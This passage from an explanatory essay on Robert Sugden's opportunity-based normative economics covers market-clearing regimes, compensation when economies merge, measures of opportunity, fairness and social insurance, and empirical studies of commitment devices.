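| Every competitive equilibrium is in the core | Every market-clearing single-price regime satisfies the strong criterion |
| As the economy grows, the core shrinks to the competitive equilibria | As the economy grows, only regimes that are almost single-price satisfy the strong criterion |

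Brennan and Kliemt describe this part of Sugden's project as restating the standard welfare theorems in terms of opportunity sets. That description fits the mathematics, but the standard theorems concern the goods people end up with, while Sugden's concern what people were free to do.

The opportunity criteria are also more demanding than Pareto optimality. Suppose that people do have consistent preferences and always prefer more money, and that a regime satisfies the Interactive Opportunity Criterion. Any feasible alternative to what they chose is then either allowable or dominated for someone. If it is allowable, each person could have taken her part of it, so she likes what she chose at least as much, and the alternative makes no one better off. If it is dominated for someone, she could have had something better than her part, so she prefers what she chose, and the alternative makes her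 worse off. The outcome is therefore Pareto optimal.

A regime can fail the test even when its outcome is Pareto optimal. Suppose Ella and Ravi have stable preferences and want to trade exactly four apples at £1 each. A quota of five apples would not affect what they do, and the outcome would still be Pareto optimal. But the regime would fail the test because they could not trade six apples for £6.

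An economist who is certain that the traders will never want to trade six may find this excessive. The case for it depends on doubting that anyone can be so certain. If what Ella wants depends on her mood or on how the apples look, the fact that she wanted four on one occasion is weak evidence that she loses nothing under a limit of five.

Economists have never fully agreed on why the first welfare theorem matters. Sugden recalls in an overview of his work that they could take it to mean that markets promote social welfare or that markets respond to what individual consumers demand, and that for decades they often did not say which. If choices reveal no stable preferences, the first interpretation is hard to maintain without purifying people's preferences. Sugden's theorems preserve something like the second interpretation.

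### What the theorem takes for granted

The assumption that people always value more money partly replaces an assumption about preferences in the older theorems, which is usually that people always want more of something. If Ravi has more apples than he wants and would be happier giving some away, the market might not bring about a gift to Ella that would benefit them both, whatever the positive price of apples. Sugden avoids this problem by not counting the absence of a dominated exchange as a loss. Giving away apples that he could sell is dominated for Ravi, so the regime can pass the test whether or not he can give them away.

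Ella may want to pay Ravi £6 for apples that sell for £4, because she thinks growers deserve more. Because the model assumes that people value having more money, it treats this too as a dominated exchange, and a regime that prevented it could still pass. The criterion therefore protects opportunities for bargains better than opportunities for generosity. But the assumption about money is much weaker than the assumption that people can rank every combination of goods. Sugden also points out that, in a model of a few markets, money can stand for spending on everything else. Assuming that Ella values more money is then close to assuming that she values more opportunity, and someone who rejects the Individual Opportunity Criterion may reject that assumption too.

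The theorem applies only if the market clears. To set the right prices, the trading institution has to be able to predict what people will choose in total, but not what each person will choose. In an appendix, Sugden shows that a market-clearing price list exists under two assumptions about total demand. The first is that small changes in prices cause only small changes in total demand. The second is that if the price of any good rises far enough, or becomes negative enough, people will collectively want more money than there is.

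He then imagines a rule that raises the price of any good that people want too much of and lowers the price of any good they want too little of. Under the first assumption, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. The second assumption ensures that none of these prices is stuck at the highest or lowest value the rule permits, so the market must clear at these prices.

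Economists usually derive such assumptions from rational preferences, but Sugden can defend them only as plausible generalisations about large economies. Irrational behaviour doesn't necessarily conflict with them. If individual shoppers suddenly buy more or less at different prices, total demand still tends to change gradually. But if many shoppers do so at the same price, there may be no price at which supply equals demand. For example, if shoppers want 120 apples at any price up to 99p but only 80 at £1 or more, and growers offer 100 whatever the price, no price in whole pence clears the market.

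The theorem also takes the context of people's choices as fixed. If Ella wants more apples when they are at the front of the stall, moving them there might raise the market-clearing price from £1 to £1.20. The regime would pass both before and after the move, although Ravi would get better terms after it. The regime in the classroom markets also passes as long as every student could trade at the market-clearing price, even if an economist trying to correct the students' preferences concluded that some mugs ended up with the wrong people.

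### What it does not show about real markets

Ella's opportunity set includes buying all ten apples, but at £1 Ravi wants to sell only four. If she asked for ten, the trading institution could not supply them at that price. Sugden acknowledges that, read literally, the model guarantees a person only the option she actually chooses. Real shops keep stock, so a customer can usually have anything she can afford as long as other people's choices stay the same. This fails if the whole town wants bread before a storm. The theorem shows that no group lacks an exchange that its members could make among themselves and that is not dominated for any of them. It therefore does not show that everyone in a market has a large set of options that are really available.

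It also does not protect anyone from changes in price. If a third person arrives with £20 to spend on apples, the price might rise to £1.50, and Ella could then afford fewer than seven apples rather than ten. She did not agree to this, and her opportunity set has shrunk. The new regime still passes, because anyone who would sell to her for £1 can now get £1.50 from someone else. Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden’s normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, notes that Sugden does not claim that more opportunity is always better at the collective level.

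The distribution of endowments matters even more. If Ella owned all the money and all the apples, Ravi would have nothing to trade. Anything he got from her would be a gift, yet free trade would still pass the test. Sugden sums up his results by saying that people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for. Being willing to pay means giving up enough to make others willing to supply it. Ravi can't meet this condition, however much he wants an apple, because he has nothing to give up.

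Neither criterion tests whether this is fair, and nor does Pareto optimality. Whether a regime passes the strong criterion depends on which endowments the economist starts from. The regime that takes £2 from Ella for Ravi fails, which can make the criterion look like a defence of whatever people happen to own. But if the government transfers the £2 first and the economist counts what they have afterwards as their endowments, the same trades at the same prices pass. The theorem therefore can't be used to decide whether the transfer is justified.

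Real markets also differ from the model in ways that economists have long recognised as limits of the standard theorems. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, mentions barriers to competition, missing markets and lack of information. Sugden cites a similar list from Kenneth Arrow, which includes public goods and externalities (the effects of a trade on people who take no part in it). In the apple economy, each person acquires goods only for herself, so the model leaves out public goods, such as a street lamp that lights the whole lane, and externalities, such as smoke drifting from one person's fire into another's house.

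Market power is easier to represent, and it can cause a regime to fail. Suppose Ella would buy three apples at £3 each, or four at £2 each. Ravi, the only seller, can earn £9 or £8, so he charges £3 and sells three. If they instead exchanged four apples for £10, Ella would get a fourth apple for £1 more and Ravi would earn £1 more. But Ella cannot get four apples for £10 at Ravi's posted price, and Ravi cannot earn £10 by selling her four at a uniform price, because she would not buy that many at £2.50 each. Since this exchange is unavailable to them, the economy fails even though each apple sells for the same price.

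The proof also assumes prices that already clear the market, without showing how anyone finds them. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden assigns that task to entrepreneurs, who profit by spotting exchanges that people would want to make. How well they do this is an empirical question.

An economy either satisfies the strong criterion or fails it. An economy with a quota of nine apples fails, and so does one that bans all trade, although the quota prevents far fewer exchanges. Almost any real economy has some restriction that would make it fail, so the criterion alone would rarely help citizens choose between policies. Bernheim pointed out this limitation. Sugden accepts it and has sketched a way to measure how far an economy falls short.

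## How can reforms be compared when some people lose options?

Sugden's strong criterion cannot rank two economies that both fail it. It also provides no way to weigh one person's gains against another's losses, and most reforms enlarge some people's opportunity sets while shrinking others'. Often this happens only because some people's trades change the prices other people face, and so what they can afford. Economists call this effect a pecuniary externality.

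### Two economies that open to each other

In his 2021 reply to critics, Sugden imagines two exchange economies with absolute barriers to trade between them. Each is in competitive equilibrium, but relative prices differ. Then the barriers are removed, and a single equilibrium replaces the two.

Sugden gives no figures, so suppose that apples cost £1 in North and £3 in South, and £2 in both after the barriers come down. Four people are affected as follows:

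| | Starts with | Could reach before | Can reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, a buyer in North | £12 | 12 apples | 6 apples |
| Ruth, a grower in North | 12 apples | £12 | £24 |
| Omar, a buyer in South | £12 | 4 apples | 6 apples |
| Lena, a grower in South | 12 apples | £36 | £24 |

Ruth and Omar gain options, and Tom and Lena lose them. Tom can still buy up to six apples, but he would have less money left over than before. By the Individual Opportunity Criterion, the change is against his interest.

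Sugden nevertheless concludes that interactive opportunity has increased. He defines a group's interactive opportunity set as the exchanges the group could make using only its members' endowments that are allowable or that are dominated for at least one member. Interactive opportunity increases when such sets expand.

The table applies this measure to the sale of one apple. Exchanges marked "missing" are again neither allowable nor dominated.

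| Exchange | Separate economies | Merged economy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sells to Omar for £2 | missing | allowable |
| Ruth sells to Omar for £1.50 | missing | dominated for Ruth |
| Ruth sells to Tom for £1 | allowable | dominated for Ruth |
| Lena sells to Omar for £3 | allowable | dominated for Omar |

Groups entirely within North or South had no missing exchanges before the merger and have none afterwards. Some groups with members on both sides, such as Ruth and Omar, had missing exchanges that the merger removes. So no group's interactive opportunity set shrinks, and some expand.

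Tom can no longer buy an apple for £1, but that exchange stays in his and Ruth's interactive opportunity set because it is now dominated for her. The measure therefore doesn't count his loss.

Under Sugden's extension, a quota of nine apples leaves more interactive opportunity than a complete ban on trading apples, if the market clears under both rules. The extension cannot rank a ban on selling apples against a ban on selling bread, because each ban prevents exchanges that the other permits.

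### Why should Tom agree?

An adviser could point out that Tom's cheap apples depended on a barrier that kept Ruth from selling to people who would pay more. If Tom wants to be free to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, he has reason to accept the same freedom for her. Sugden argues that everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range can grow or shrink as others use theirs.

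This argument supports open markets in general better than it supports this merger. Over a lifetime, Tom may gain from many changes in trade and lose from a few. He may even gain from this one if South sells bread cheaply. But if he buys only apples and expects no other reforms, the adviser can tell him only that other people's opportunities have grown. A planner could accept that as sufficient, but Sugden's adviser has to show Tom that the change serves his own interests, and the measure of interactive opportunity does not show that.

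### Letting people keep what they chose

Dold and Rizzo said that Sugden's analysis applies only to nested opportunity sets, where one set contains the other. Sugden replied that this restriction applies only to individual opportunity. But individuals need to judge reforms too. Suppose Ines lives in North and has £6 and 6 apples. Before the merger, she could end up with at most 12 apples or £12. Afterwards, she can have at most 9 apples or £18. Neither set contains the other, so she cannot use the individual criterion to rank them.

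Crettez's *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* proposes a test for reforms that take options away from some people. A reform is admissible if people can stick to their initial choices and the new regime satisfies the strong criterion. Crettez bases the test on the idea that people are responsible for not taking options they could have had, so losing those options does not count against the reform. They have no such responsibility for options that were out of their reach.

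Crettez illustrates the test with countries that move from autarky, in which each trades only within its own borders, to free trade. Suppose that before the merger Tom bought five apples from Ruth for £5, which left him with £7. At the new price, five apples would leave him with only £2, so the merger fails the test unless he receives compensation. The compensating transfer is:

transfer = (new price − old price) × apples bought under autarky

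Sales count as negative purchases, so Tom receives £5 and Ruth pays £5. Tom now has £17, so he can still buy five apples for £10 and keep £7. Ruth can sell five apples for £10, pay the £5, and also end up as she did before the reform. In South the price has fallen, so buyers compensate growers. The transfers within each country add up to zero because every apple bought was sold by someone else. The new regime also passes the strong criterion if £2 still clears the market after the transfers and the economist counts people's holdings after the transfers as their endowments.

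Tom also gains some options, since he could now buy no apples and keep £17. But he can afford only eight whole apples, and he could once have bought twelve. This loss matters if his choices depend on context. He may have bought five because he had just eaten, and may want ten next week. He can regard last week's choice as his own without being committed to repeating it. The transfer keeps that choice available, but Sugden's argument for opportunity was largely about choices a person might make later.

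Such a scheme would also be hard to run. The government would need to know what each person had traded, and anyone in North who expected the reform could buy extra apples to qualify for a larger transfer.

### Can we measure the size of an opportunity set?

If opportunity sets had sizes, Ines could compare hers without waiting for one to contain the other. The simplest way to measure a set is to count its options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to this rule:

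- Sets with only one option all offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

Under the first axiom, a commuter who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take the bus. If both can now also cycle, they still have equal freedom under the third axiom. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom, however good or bad the options are. The second axiom ensures that a larger set always ranks higher.

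Counting options is misleading when some of them are nearly identical. Suppose one commuter can take only the train and another only a blue bus, and the city then gives both commuters the option of a red bus on the same route as the blue one. By the third axiom they still have equal freedom, but the first commuter can now choose between train and bus, while the second can choose only the colour of the bus. An economist could instead count groups of similar options, with both buses in one group. She would then have to decide how similar options must be to share a group, and a simple count of groups would treat the difference between a bus and a tram like the difference between a bus and working from home.

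Counting options works even worse in a market. If Tom has £12 and can buy only whole apples, he has thirteen options when apples are £1 each, including buying none, and seven when they are £2. If the shop also sells half apples, the numbers become twenty-five and thirteen, though nothing important has changed. If he can buy any fraction of an apple, he has infinitely many options at either price.

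Another approach is to give more weight to options that people have reason to want. An economist could rank each set of options by the one the chooser most prefers, but then extra options add nothing if the old favourite is still the best. This method also requires a stable ranking, which Tom may not have. The economist could instead use the preferences he might have in future, or those a reasonable person might have. *Freedom and Opportunity*, an article on including the value of options in measures of freedom, argues that all three approaches leave important conceptual problems unsolved. It suggests that the measures differ because they apply different moral standards to the options, not because they understand freedom differently.

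Deciding whose preferences matter is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure opportunity without judging what is good for people. If the economist considers only the preferences of reasonable people, she has to decide who is reasonable. If she considers every possible preference, almost any option could matter to somebody, and she is close to simply counting options.

### Opportunities nobody can list

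In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposed measuring how much opportunity a person has to satisfy preferences in general, rather than their actual preferences. But the subtitle of his 2003 paper, *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, refers to "the impossibility of measuring it". In his 2010 paper, Sugden argues that measures based on the contents of an opportunity set miss open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value.

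Two towns can have identical shops but different rules for opening new ones. In one town anyone can open a business, while in the other newcomers need permission from the existing shopkeepers. A list of what residents can buy today would be the same for both. Residents' opportunities differ partly because of products that nobody has thought of yet, which an economist cannot list. Sugden's alternative, which he calls opportunity as mutual advantage, does not require anyone to specify what opportunity sets contain.

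For questions about fair distribution, he suggests comparing real incomes, meaning incomes adjusted for prices. Suppose Tom usually spends £6 on six apples and £6 on other things. When the price of an apple rises from £1 to £2, the same purchases cost £18, so his £12 buys two-thirds of what it did and his real income has fallen by a third. If Omar spent his £12 in the same proportions, he bought two apples at £3 each and spent £6 on other things. With apples now at £2, these purchases cost £10, so his real income has risen by a fifth. An economist can compare these changes without listing everything that Tom and Omar could have bought.

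Sugden thinks real income is a meaningful measure if opportunity as mutual advantage is secure. That condition seems sensible, because a large income is of little use to someone who may spend it only on rationed goods or who cannot buy from willing sellers.

The calculation still depends on what people actually choose. Tom's loss would be a half if he spent everything on apples, and zero if he never bought them. If his spending depends on how shops display their goods, so does the measured change in his real income. An economist can reduce this problem by averaging over many purchases or people, but the average will be less accurate for any one person. Real income also does not determine whether Omar's gain justifies Tom's loss.

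### Why markets cannot be fair

The strong criterion takes endowments as given, so it does not test whether they are fair. Sugden also argues that "markets cannot be fair", even if people start out equal, because what each person can buy or earn depends on choices that others have not yet made. What a student earns after training for a career, for example, depends on what employers and customers want years later.

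His main opponents are luck egalitarians, who want society to compensate people for bad luck they could not control, but not for the results of their own choices. John Roemer, one of the best known, models a society in which people start equal and those who try equally hard get equal outcomes. A perfectly informed planning agency could design a market economy to achieve this.

Sugden accepts part of the ideal of equal opportunity. His paper *Living with unfairness* (2004) argues that markets are compatible with equal starting points, judged by what everyone knows at the time, but not with equal rewards for equal effort. His reason comes from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who described markets as a way of using knowledge scattered among many people.

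Sugden (2023), in *Relational equality, mutual benefit and social insurance*, describes shipwreck survivors who are equal except in their beliefs about how to turn the island's resources into useful goods. For example, one survivor might plant yams on the hillside while another works just as hard planting them near the beach, and only the hillside crop might grow. Nobody could have designed fair insurance against this beforehand, because nobody knew which soil was better. If the group always shared harvests equally, each survivor would have less reason to look for better soil.

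This argument is strong against full equalisation but weaker against partial equalisation. The successful planter might still have experimented if she had expected to keep only two-thirds of the extra yams. Sugden agrees that society can partly compensate people.

Many people seem to care about luck. Sugden cites experiments in which participants work, their output is pooled, and someone divides it. People are more willing to even out differences due to luck than differences due to choices. This seems to be a problem for an economist who addresses citizens and takes their interests as they see them. Sugden objects that the experiments implicitly cast people as a "Just Distributor", who controls all of society's goods and hands out rewards according to merit. No one has that role in a market. Still, citizens might want their tax system to correct for luck even though they know no such distributor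 exists.

### Insurance for the losers

Sugden's case for redistribution begins with an isolated island where people farm, fish and trade a few handmade goods. They are poor but have roughly equal opportunities. Traders from a large, distant economy arrive, and the islanders must decide together whether to open their market. Trade would almost certainly raise their total income and make most of them richer, but some, such as the artisans, would probably lose.

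A prudent islander would want insurance before agreeing. He would also want the others to keep supporting the policy, which they are more likely to do if they all expect to share in the gains. Sugden therefore recommends tax-funded social insurance that gives every islander an opportunity to share in the extra income from trade. Contributions would be compulsory, and people could claim even if their own earlier decisions had helped cause their losses. Compensation would be partial, as in a commercial policy with an excess, because full compensation for bad luck would stop the market from working as a way to discover what people want.

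Such insurance is the most promising answer to Tom. Ruth gains from the merger and lives in the same country, so the government can tax her to help him. But partial compensation may leave him worse off than if the barriers had stayed up. Sugden says that a market system needs a credible guarantee that most people will benefit in the long run, yet he also says that a contractarian must show each participant that the scheme benefits him. An elderly artisan who loses his trade may not live long enough to gain. The islanders can meet the stricter standard if they all agree before they know who will lose, but Sugden admits some losses might be predictable.

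A critic who cares about fairness will find the insurance inadequate for another reason, which is that Sugden justifies payments to losers by their benefit to everyone who takes part, not by the injustice of undeserved losses. If the losers had no political influence and would tolerate the market anyway, he would lose one reason to pay them, although prudent people might still want the insurance for themselves.

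The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a justification that does not depend on gains from trade. She also rejects luck egalitarianism, partly because it would deny help to people whose own imprudence caused their troubles. She thinks a democratic state owes its citizens whatever they need to live as equals and avoid domination, including a minimum standard of living. Sugden regards her argument and his own as complementary. Hers is more secure for a citizen whose work has little market value, because that citizen's claim does not depend on what others gain by trading with him.

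They agree less about payments to people who choose not to work. Rawls wrote that people who surf all day at Malibu must support themselves, and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied by defending their right to an unconditional basic income. Sugden sides with Rawls because he thinks those who share in the gains from cooperation should be willing to share its burdens. Van Parijs argued from the principle that everyone is entitled to a share of unearned rents, for which Anderson has expressed some support. Ruth's extra £1 an apple could be such a rent, since she did nothing to remove the barriers.

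## Can fewer options make people better off?

Economists assume that adding options to a person's opportunity set never makes them worse off, whether they measure opportunity by counting options or by comparing real incomes. Some people act as if this were false. For example, a man who is trying to stop drinking asks his hotel to empty the minibar before he arrives. He thinks he is better off, even though he has a dozen fewer options and pays the same price for the room.

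A commitment device is an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. If people have good reason to use commitment devices, the Individual Opportunity Criterion is wrong in at least some cases.

### Two accounts of temptation

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz traced the problem to tastes that change over time. Someone makes the best plan she can for the coming year. When June arrives, she no longer wants what she planned for June, although she has learned nothing new. If she expects this, she can bind herself in advance or settle for the best plan she will actually carry out.

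This pattern can arise if a person counts anything she has to wait for at half its value. If she can have 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, she compares 200 with 150 and takes the money today. If she can have 200 in six months or 300 in seven, she compares 100 with 150 and prefers to wait. Six months later she faces the first choice again, changes her mind and takes the 200.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) asked 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines questions like these. About 28 per cent were more patient about the distant choice than the immediate one, as in the example, but about 20 per cent showed the opposite pattern, which Ashraf and colleagues attribute mostly to noise. If they are right, some of the answers in the expected direction are probably noise too.

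The economists Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a different account in 2001, in which a tempting option can do harm even if nobody takes it. Each dish on a menu has two numbers. The first, *u*, is how good the diner thinks the dish is when she decides where to eat. The second, *v*, is how much it tempts her at the table. She values a menu as follows:

value of menu = highest (*u* + *v*) − highest *v*

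Suppose that salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, while cake has *u* = 2 and *v* = 2.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cake only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Salad and cake | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At the restaurant that serves both, she eats the salad, because its total of 5 is higher than the cake's 4. This is the same meal she eats at the salad bar, but the menu is worth 2 less to her because she has to resist the cake. If the cake tempted her more, with *v* = 4, its total would be 6 and she would eat it. The longer menu would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone.

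On Strotz's account, adding cake to a diner's menu harms her only if she will eat it, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner can be worse off even if she resists it. Their diner is a harder case for Sugden than someone who breaks her plans, because she makes no mistake and has a stable ranking that puts a small menu above a larger one that contains it.

An economist could discover this only by watching her choose between the restaurants, since she orders salad at both. Séverine Toussaert ran a similar test in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018). People worked on a tedious attention task and were tempted to read a story instead. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred to work without access to the story, although they expected to resist it. When some of these people got access anyway, nearly all did resist. The stakes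 were small, but the result suggests that people like the diner exist.

### A market for people who change their minds

Sugden explains in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship* why competition often pushes entrepreneurs to offer more options, even if people want shorter menus. He imagines planning on a Friday to spend a sunny Saturday cleaning the patio and tidying the shed, but when he feels the sun on Saturday, he goes to the beach instead. The owner of a seaside café has read the forecast and bought extra crab for sandwiches because she expected people to come on impulse. She prepared for what he would want on Saturday, regardless of his plans on Friday.

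In a less flattering example from Thaler and Sunstein, a traveller at O'Hare Airport in Chicago is heading for a stand that sells fruit and yoghurt when she smells cinnamon buns across the walkway. They describe her as having two selves, a far-sighted "Planner" and a short-sighted "Doer". The bun seller and the café owner both cater to the Doer. Sugden doubts that most people's Planners really prefer the yoghurt, but his main argument is that people have reason to value markets that serve them as Doers.

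The argument relies on McQuillin and Sugden's storage economy. Sugden notes that the apple economy leaves few ways for a person to be inconsistent, because everyone trades once. Storage adds time, so people can also depart from their own plans.

The simplest version has two periods and two goods, wine and money, where money stands for all other consumption. Everyone has the same tastes, starts with one unit of each good, and can store either at no cost. In period 1, each consumer wants to spend a quarter of his budget on wine and the rest on other things, and he plans to do the same in period 2. But when period 2 arrives, he wants to spend three-quarters on wine.

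He does not foresee this, and he trades in period 1 as if there will be no market in period 2. The outcome depends on whether the economy also contains traders who can predict prices and profit from any difference between them.

| | Without traders | With traders |
|---|---|---|
| Price of wine in period 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Price of wine in period 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wine each person drinks in period 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
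| Wine each person drinks in period 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Other consumption in period 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Other consumption in period 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without traders, wine is cheap when people don't much want it and expensive when they do. With traders, each consumer sells half a unit of wine in period 1 and buys half a unit back in period 2, in effect trading with himself at another date. The traders compete until prices in the two periods are equal and they make no profit.

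Sugden treats the two selves as one continuing person, as he does with Joe and his lottery ticket. Each self is responsible for the decisions in its own period, and the traders let the consumer act on what he wants in both periods.

More generally, the market gives consumers every opportunity for feasible voluntary exchange that they collectively want to use, for the same reason as in the apple economy. If a consumer complains that the market denied him some combination of wine and money, that combination must have cost more than his original holdings were worth, so at least one person trading with him would have done better at the market price.

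### Can the market sell him a lock?

Charlie might instead complain that in period 1 he would have liked to make it impossible to buy extra wine in period 2. The result does not cover this complaint, because the opportunities in the model are combinations of goods, and being unable to buy wine is not one of them.

By his period-1 standards, the complaint has some merit. In that period, he judges a pair of consumption levels by averaging this formula over the two periods:

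0.75 × ln(money) + 0.25 × ln(wine)

The formula scores his actual consumption at −0.69 without traders and −0.84 with them, where higher is better, so the traders make him worse off by his period-1 standards. Before they arrived, the high price of wine in period 2 worked like a commitment device, because it led him to drink exactly what he had planned. By his period-2 standards, however, the traders make him better off. The period-2 formula, which swaps the two weights, scores his period-2 consumption at −0.69 without traders and −0.56 with them.

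If he alone could stick to his plan while wine still cost 1 in both periods, his period-1 score would rise to −0.56. He might pay for that, but in the model he would never buy a lock because he does not expect to need one. Ashraf and colleagues similarly argue that real banks may not find a commitment product profitable if most customers have no self-control problem or do not realise they have one.

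A customer who does foresee the problem creates a further difficulty for the seller. Suppose Clare wants to save £20 for a concert on Saturday, so on Monday she gives the money to a friend and tells him not to return it before the weekend. On Friday she wants to go to dinner and asks for it back. Under the storage model of a continuing person, Clare's Friday self makes Friday's decisions, so her friend should return the money. But then she could not commit herself on Monday, as she wanted to. Even if she takes responsibility for both requests, as Sugden's responsible person would, her friend still has to decide which one to follow.

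Anyone who sells commitment has to refuse when the same customer later asks to be released, and she may offer to pay for it. A competitor may also help her get around the restriction, for instance by lending her £20 for dinner. Sugden mentions an alternative that could suit people who are able to keep resolutions. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that if commitment devices are costly, both selves may gain when a person makes a resolution and keeps it without one.

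### Savings accounts and cigarettes

Some businesses sell people ways to restrict their own future choices, and economists have tested whether people buy them. A bank in the Philippines worked with Ashraf and colleagues to create an account from which clients could not withdraw until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary one, so clients got no financial reward for accepting the restriction. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them, or 28 per cent, opened one. Most also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock.

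After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in a control group. This difference is about four-fifths of the offer group's average savings at the start, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A third group had a similar visit from bank staff without the offer, because a visit alone might encourage people to save. The difference in average savings growth between this group and the offer group could easily be chance, but people given the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by a fifth or more.

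Half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Within the year, 110 accounts reached the date the client had chosen, and clients left the money in 109 of them. They may have liked the restriction and wanted to keep it. But because so many accounts were nearly empty, the cause could also be the inertia that keeps American employees in whatever pension scheme they start with.

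In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect, given that the account cost smokers who quit only the use of their money until the test.

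Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board. It is hard to dismiss the result over these ties, because the study used random assignment and urine tests.

### Choosing to be paid less

For *Self-Control at Work* (2013), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied data-entry workers for a year. The study covered 102 employees of an Indian firm, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they produced too little and gave them nothing extra if they produced a lot.

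In a made-up example, an ordinary contract pays $1 a page. The stricter contract also pays $1 a page to a worker who types at least 40 pages, but only 50 cents a page to one who types fewer. It never pays more than the ordinary contract, and it pays a worker who types 30 pages $15 instead of $30.

Workers chose the stricter contract 36 per cent of the time, and using it raised their output by as much as an 18 per cent increase in the rate of pay would have. They also worked harder as payday approached, as one would expect of people who give too little weight to money they have to wait for. In the version published in 2015, Kaur and colleagues report that the workers who responded most to payday also tended to respond most to the contract, and that this correlation grew with experience. That pattern would be hard to explain if workers had chosen the contract out of confusion.

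These workers are a problem for Sugden's formal test as well as for the Individual Opportunity Criterion. The test assumes that nobody has reason to want a dominated option, and the stricter contract is dominated because it pays the same or less for any given amount of work. A regime that banned such contracts would therefore do no worse on the test, although many workers wanted them and earned more by using them.

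### Commitments that fail

Commitment can also make people poorer. The economist John ran an experiment with 913 low-income people in the Philippines. One group could sign up for a savings plan with regular instalments, and each client chose the plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Another group could open an account that restricted withdrawals. According to *When Commitment Fails*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the experiment, 27 per cent of those offered the instalment plan took it up, compared with 42 per cent for the restricted account.

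The instalment plan greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of clients who took it defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many of them chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Someone who knows she will be tempted, but underestimates how strongly, may sign a contract that costs her money and doesn't help. In line with this, people who seemed to understand their self-control problems were less likely to sign up and to default.

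This is a problem both for Sugden and for people who want to shrink opportunity sets. Most of these clients voluntarily accepted a restriction and seem to have been worse off for it. If people can be wrong about which restrictions will help them, an economist can't treat a client's agreement as proof that less opportunity was in the client's interest.

### Why do so few people sign up?

Most people in the savings and smoking experiments turned commitment down. David Laibson's *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015) argues that someone with a self-control problem will pay for commitment only if she foresees the problem and the price is not too high. She may also refuse because she is unsure what she will need later. If Clare might need her £20 on Friday to get home, a lock that stops her spending it on dinner could leave her stranded.

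On this account, demand can be low even if people regret a lot of spending. The 89 per cent of smokers who refused the contract may include people who enjoy smoking, people who wrongly expect to stop unaided and people who can't spare the deposit. For their refusal to show that few people have a problem they would acknowledge, as Sugden argues, most of them must be people who enjoy smoking.

High take-up of commitment contracts can mislead too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. Members could choose between a payment with no conditions and the same payment only if they visited often enough. Many chose the conditional payment, and they exercised more as a result. But the experiment also offered contracts that paid members only if they kept their visits below a limit. About half of the people who took a contract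 to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

Few people can have a self-control problem in both directions. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many of the choices reflected noise in how people valued the contracts, or mistaken beliefs about themselves. Whether people took up a contract was only weakly related to separate measures of their impatience. When the experimenters gave some members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off on average.

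These results weaken arguments based only on take-up. They weaken the evidence from the Indian firm less, because workers there used the contracts repeatedly and the same people responded to payday and to penalties.

### Too many jams

Extra options might also do harm by making it hard to choose at all. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper describe a grocery shop tasting table that sometimes had 24 jams and sometimes 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

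Later studies often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined 99 results to explain that variation, and found that large selections were more likely to cause trouble when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or they wanted to choose with little effort.

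Sugden's theory is meant for people with incoherent preferences, and being unsure what one likes is close to that, so he cannot dismiss choice overload as outside its scope. But the jam experiment does not show that shoppers would rather visit a shop with six jams. Someone who walks away from 24 jars has lost a few minutes and may come back tomorrow. The grocer can also put six favourites at the front and still stock the rest, as with the operas in the library. This would not help the diner who is made worse off by every temptation she can see.

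### Is a lock one more option?

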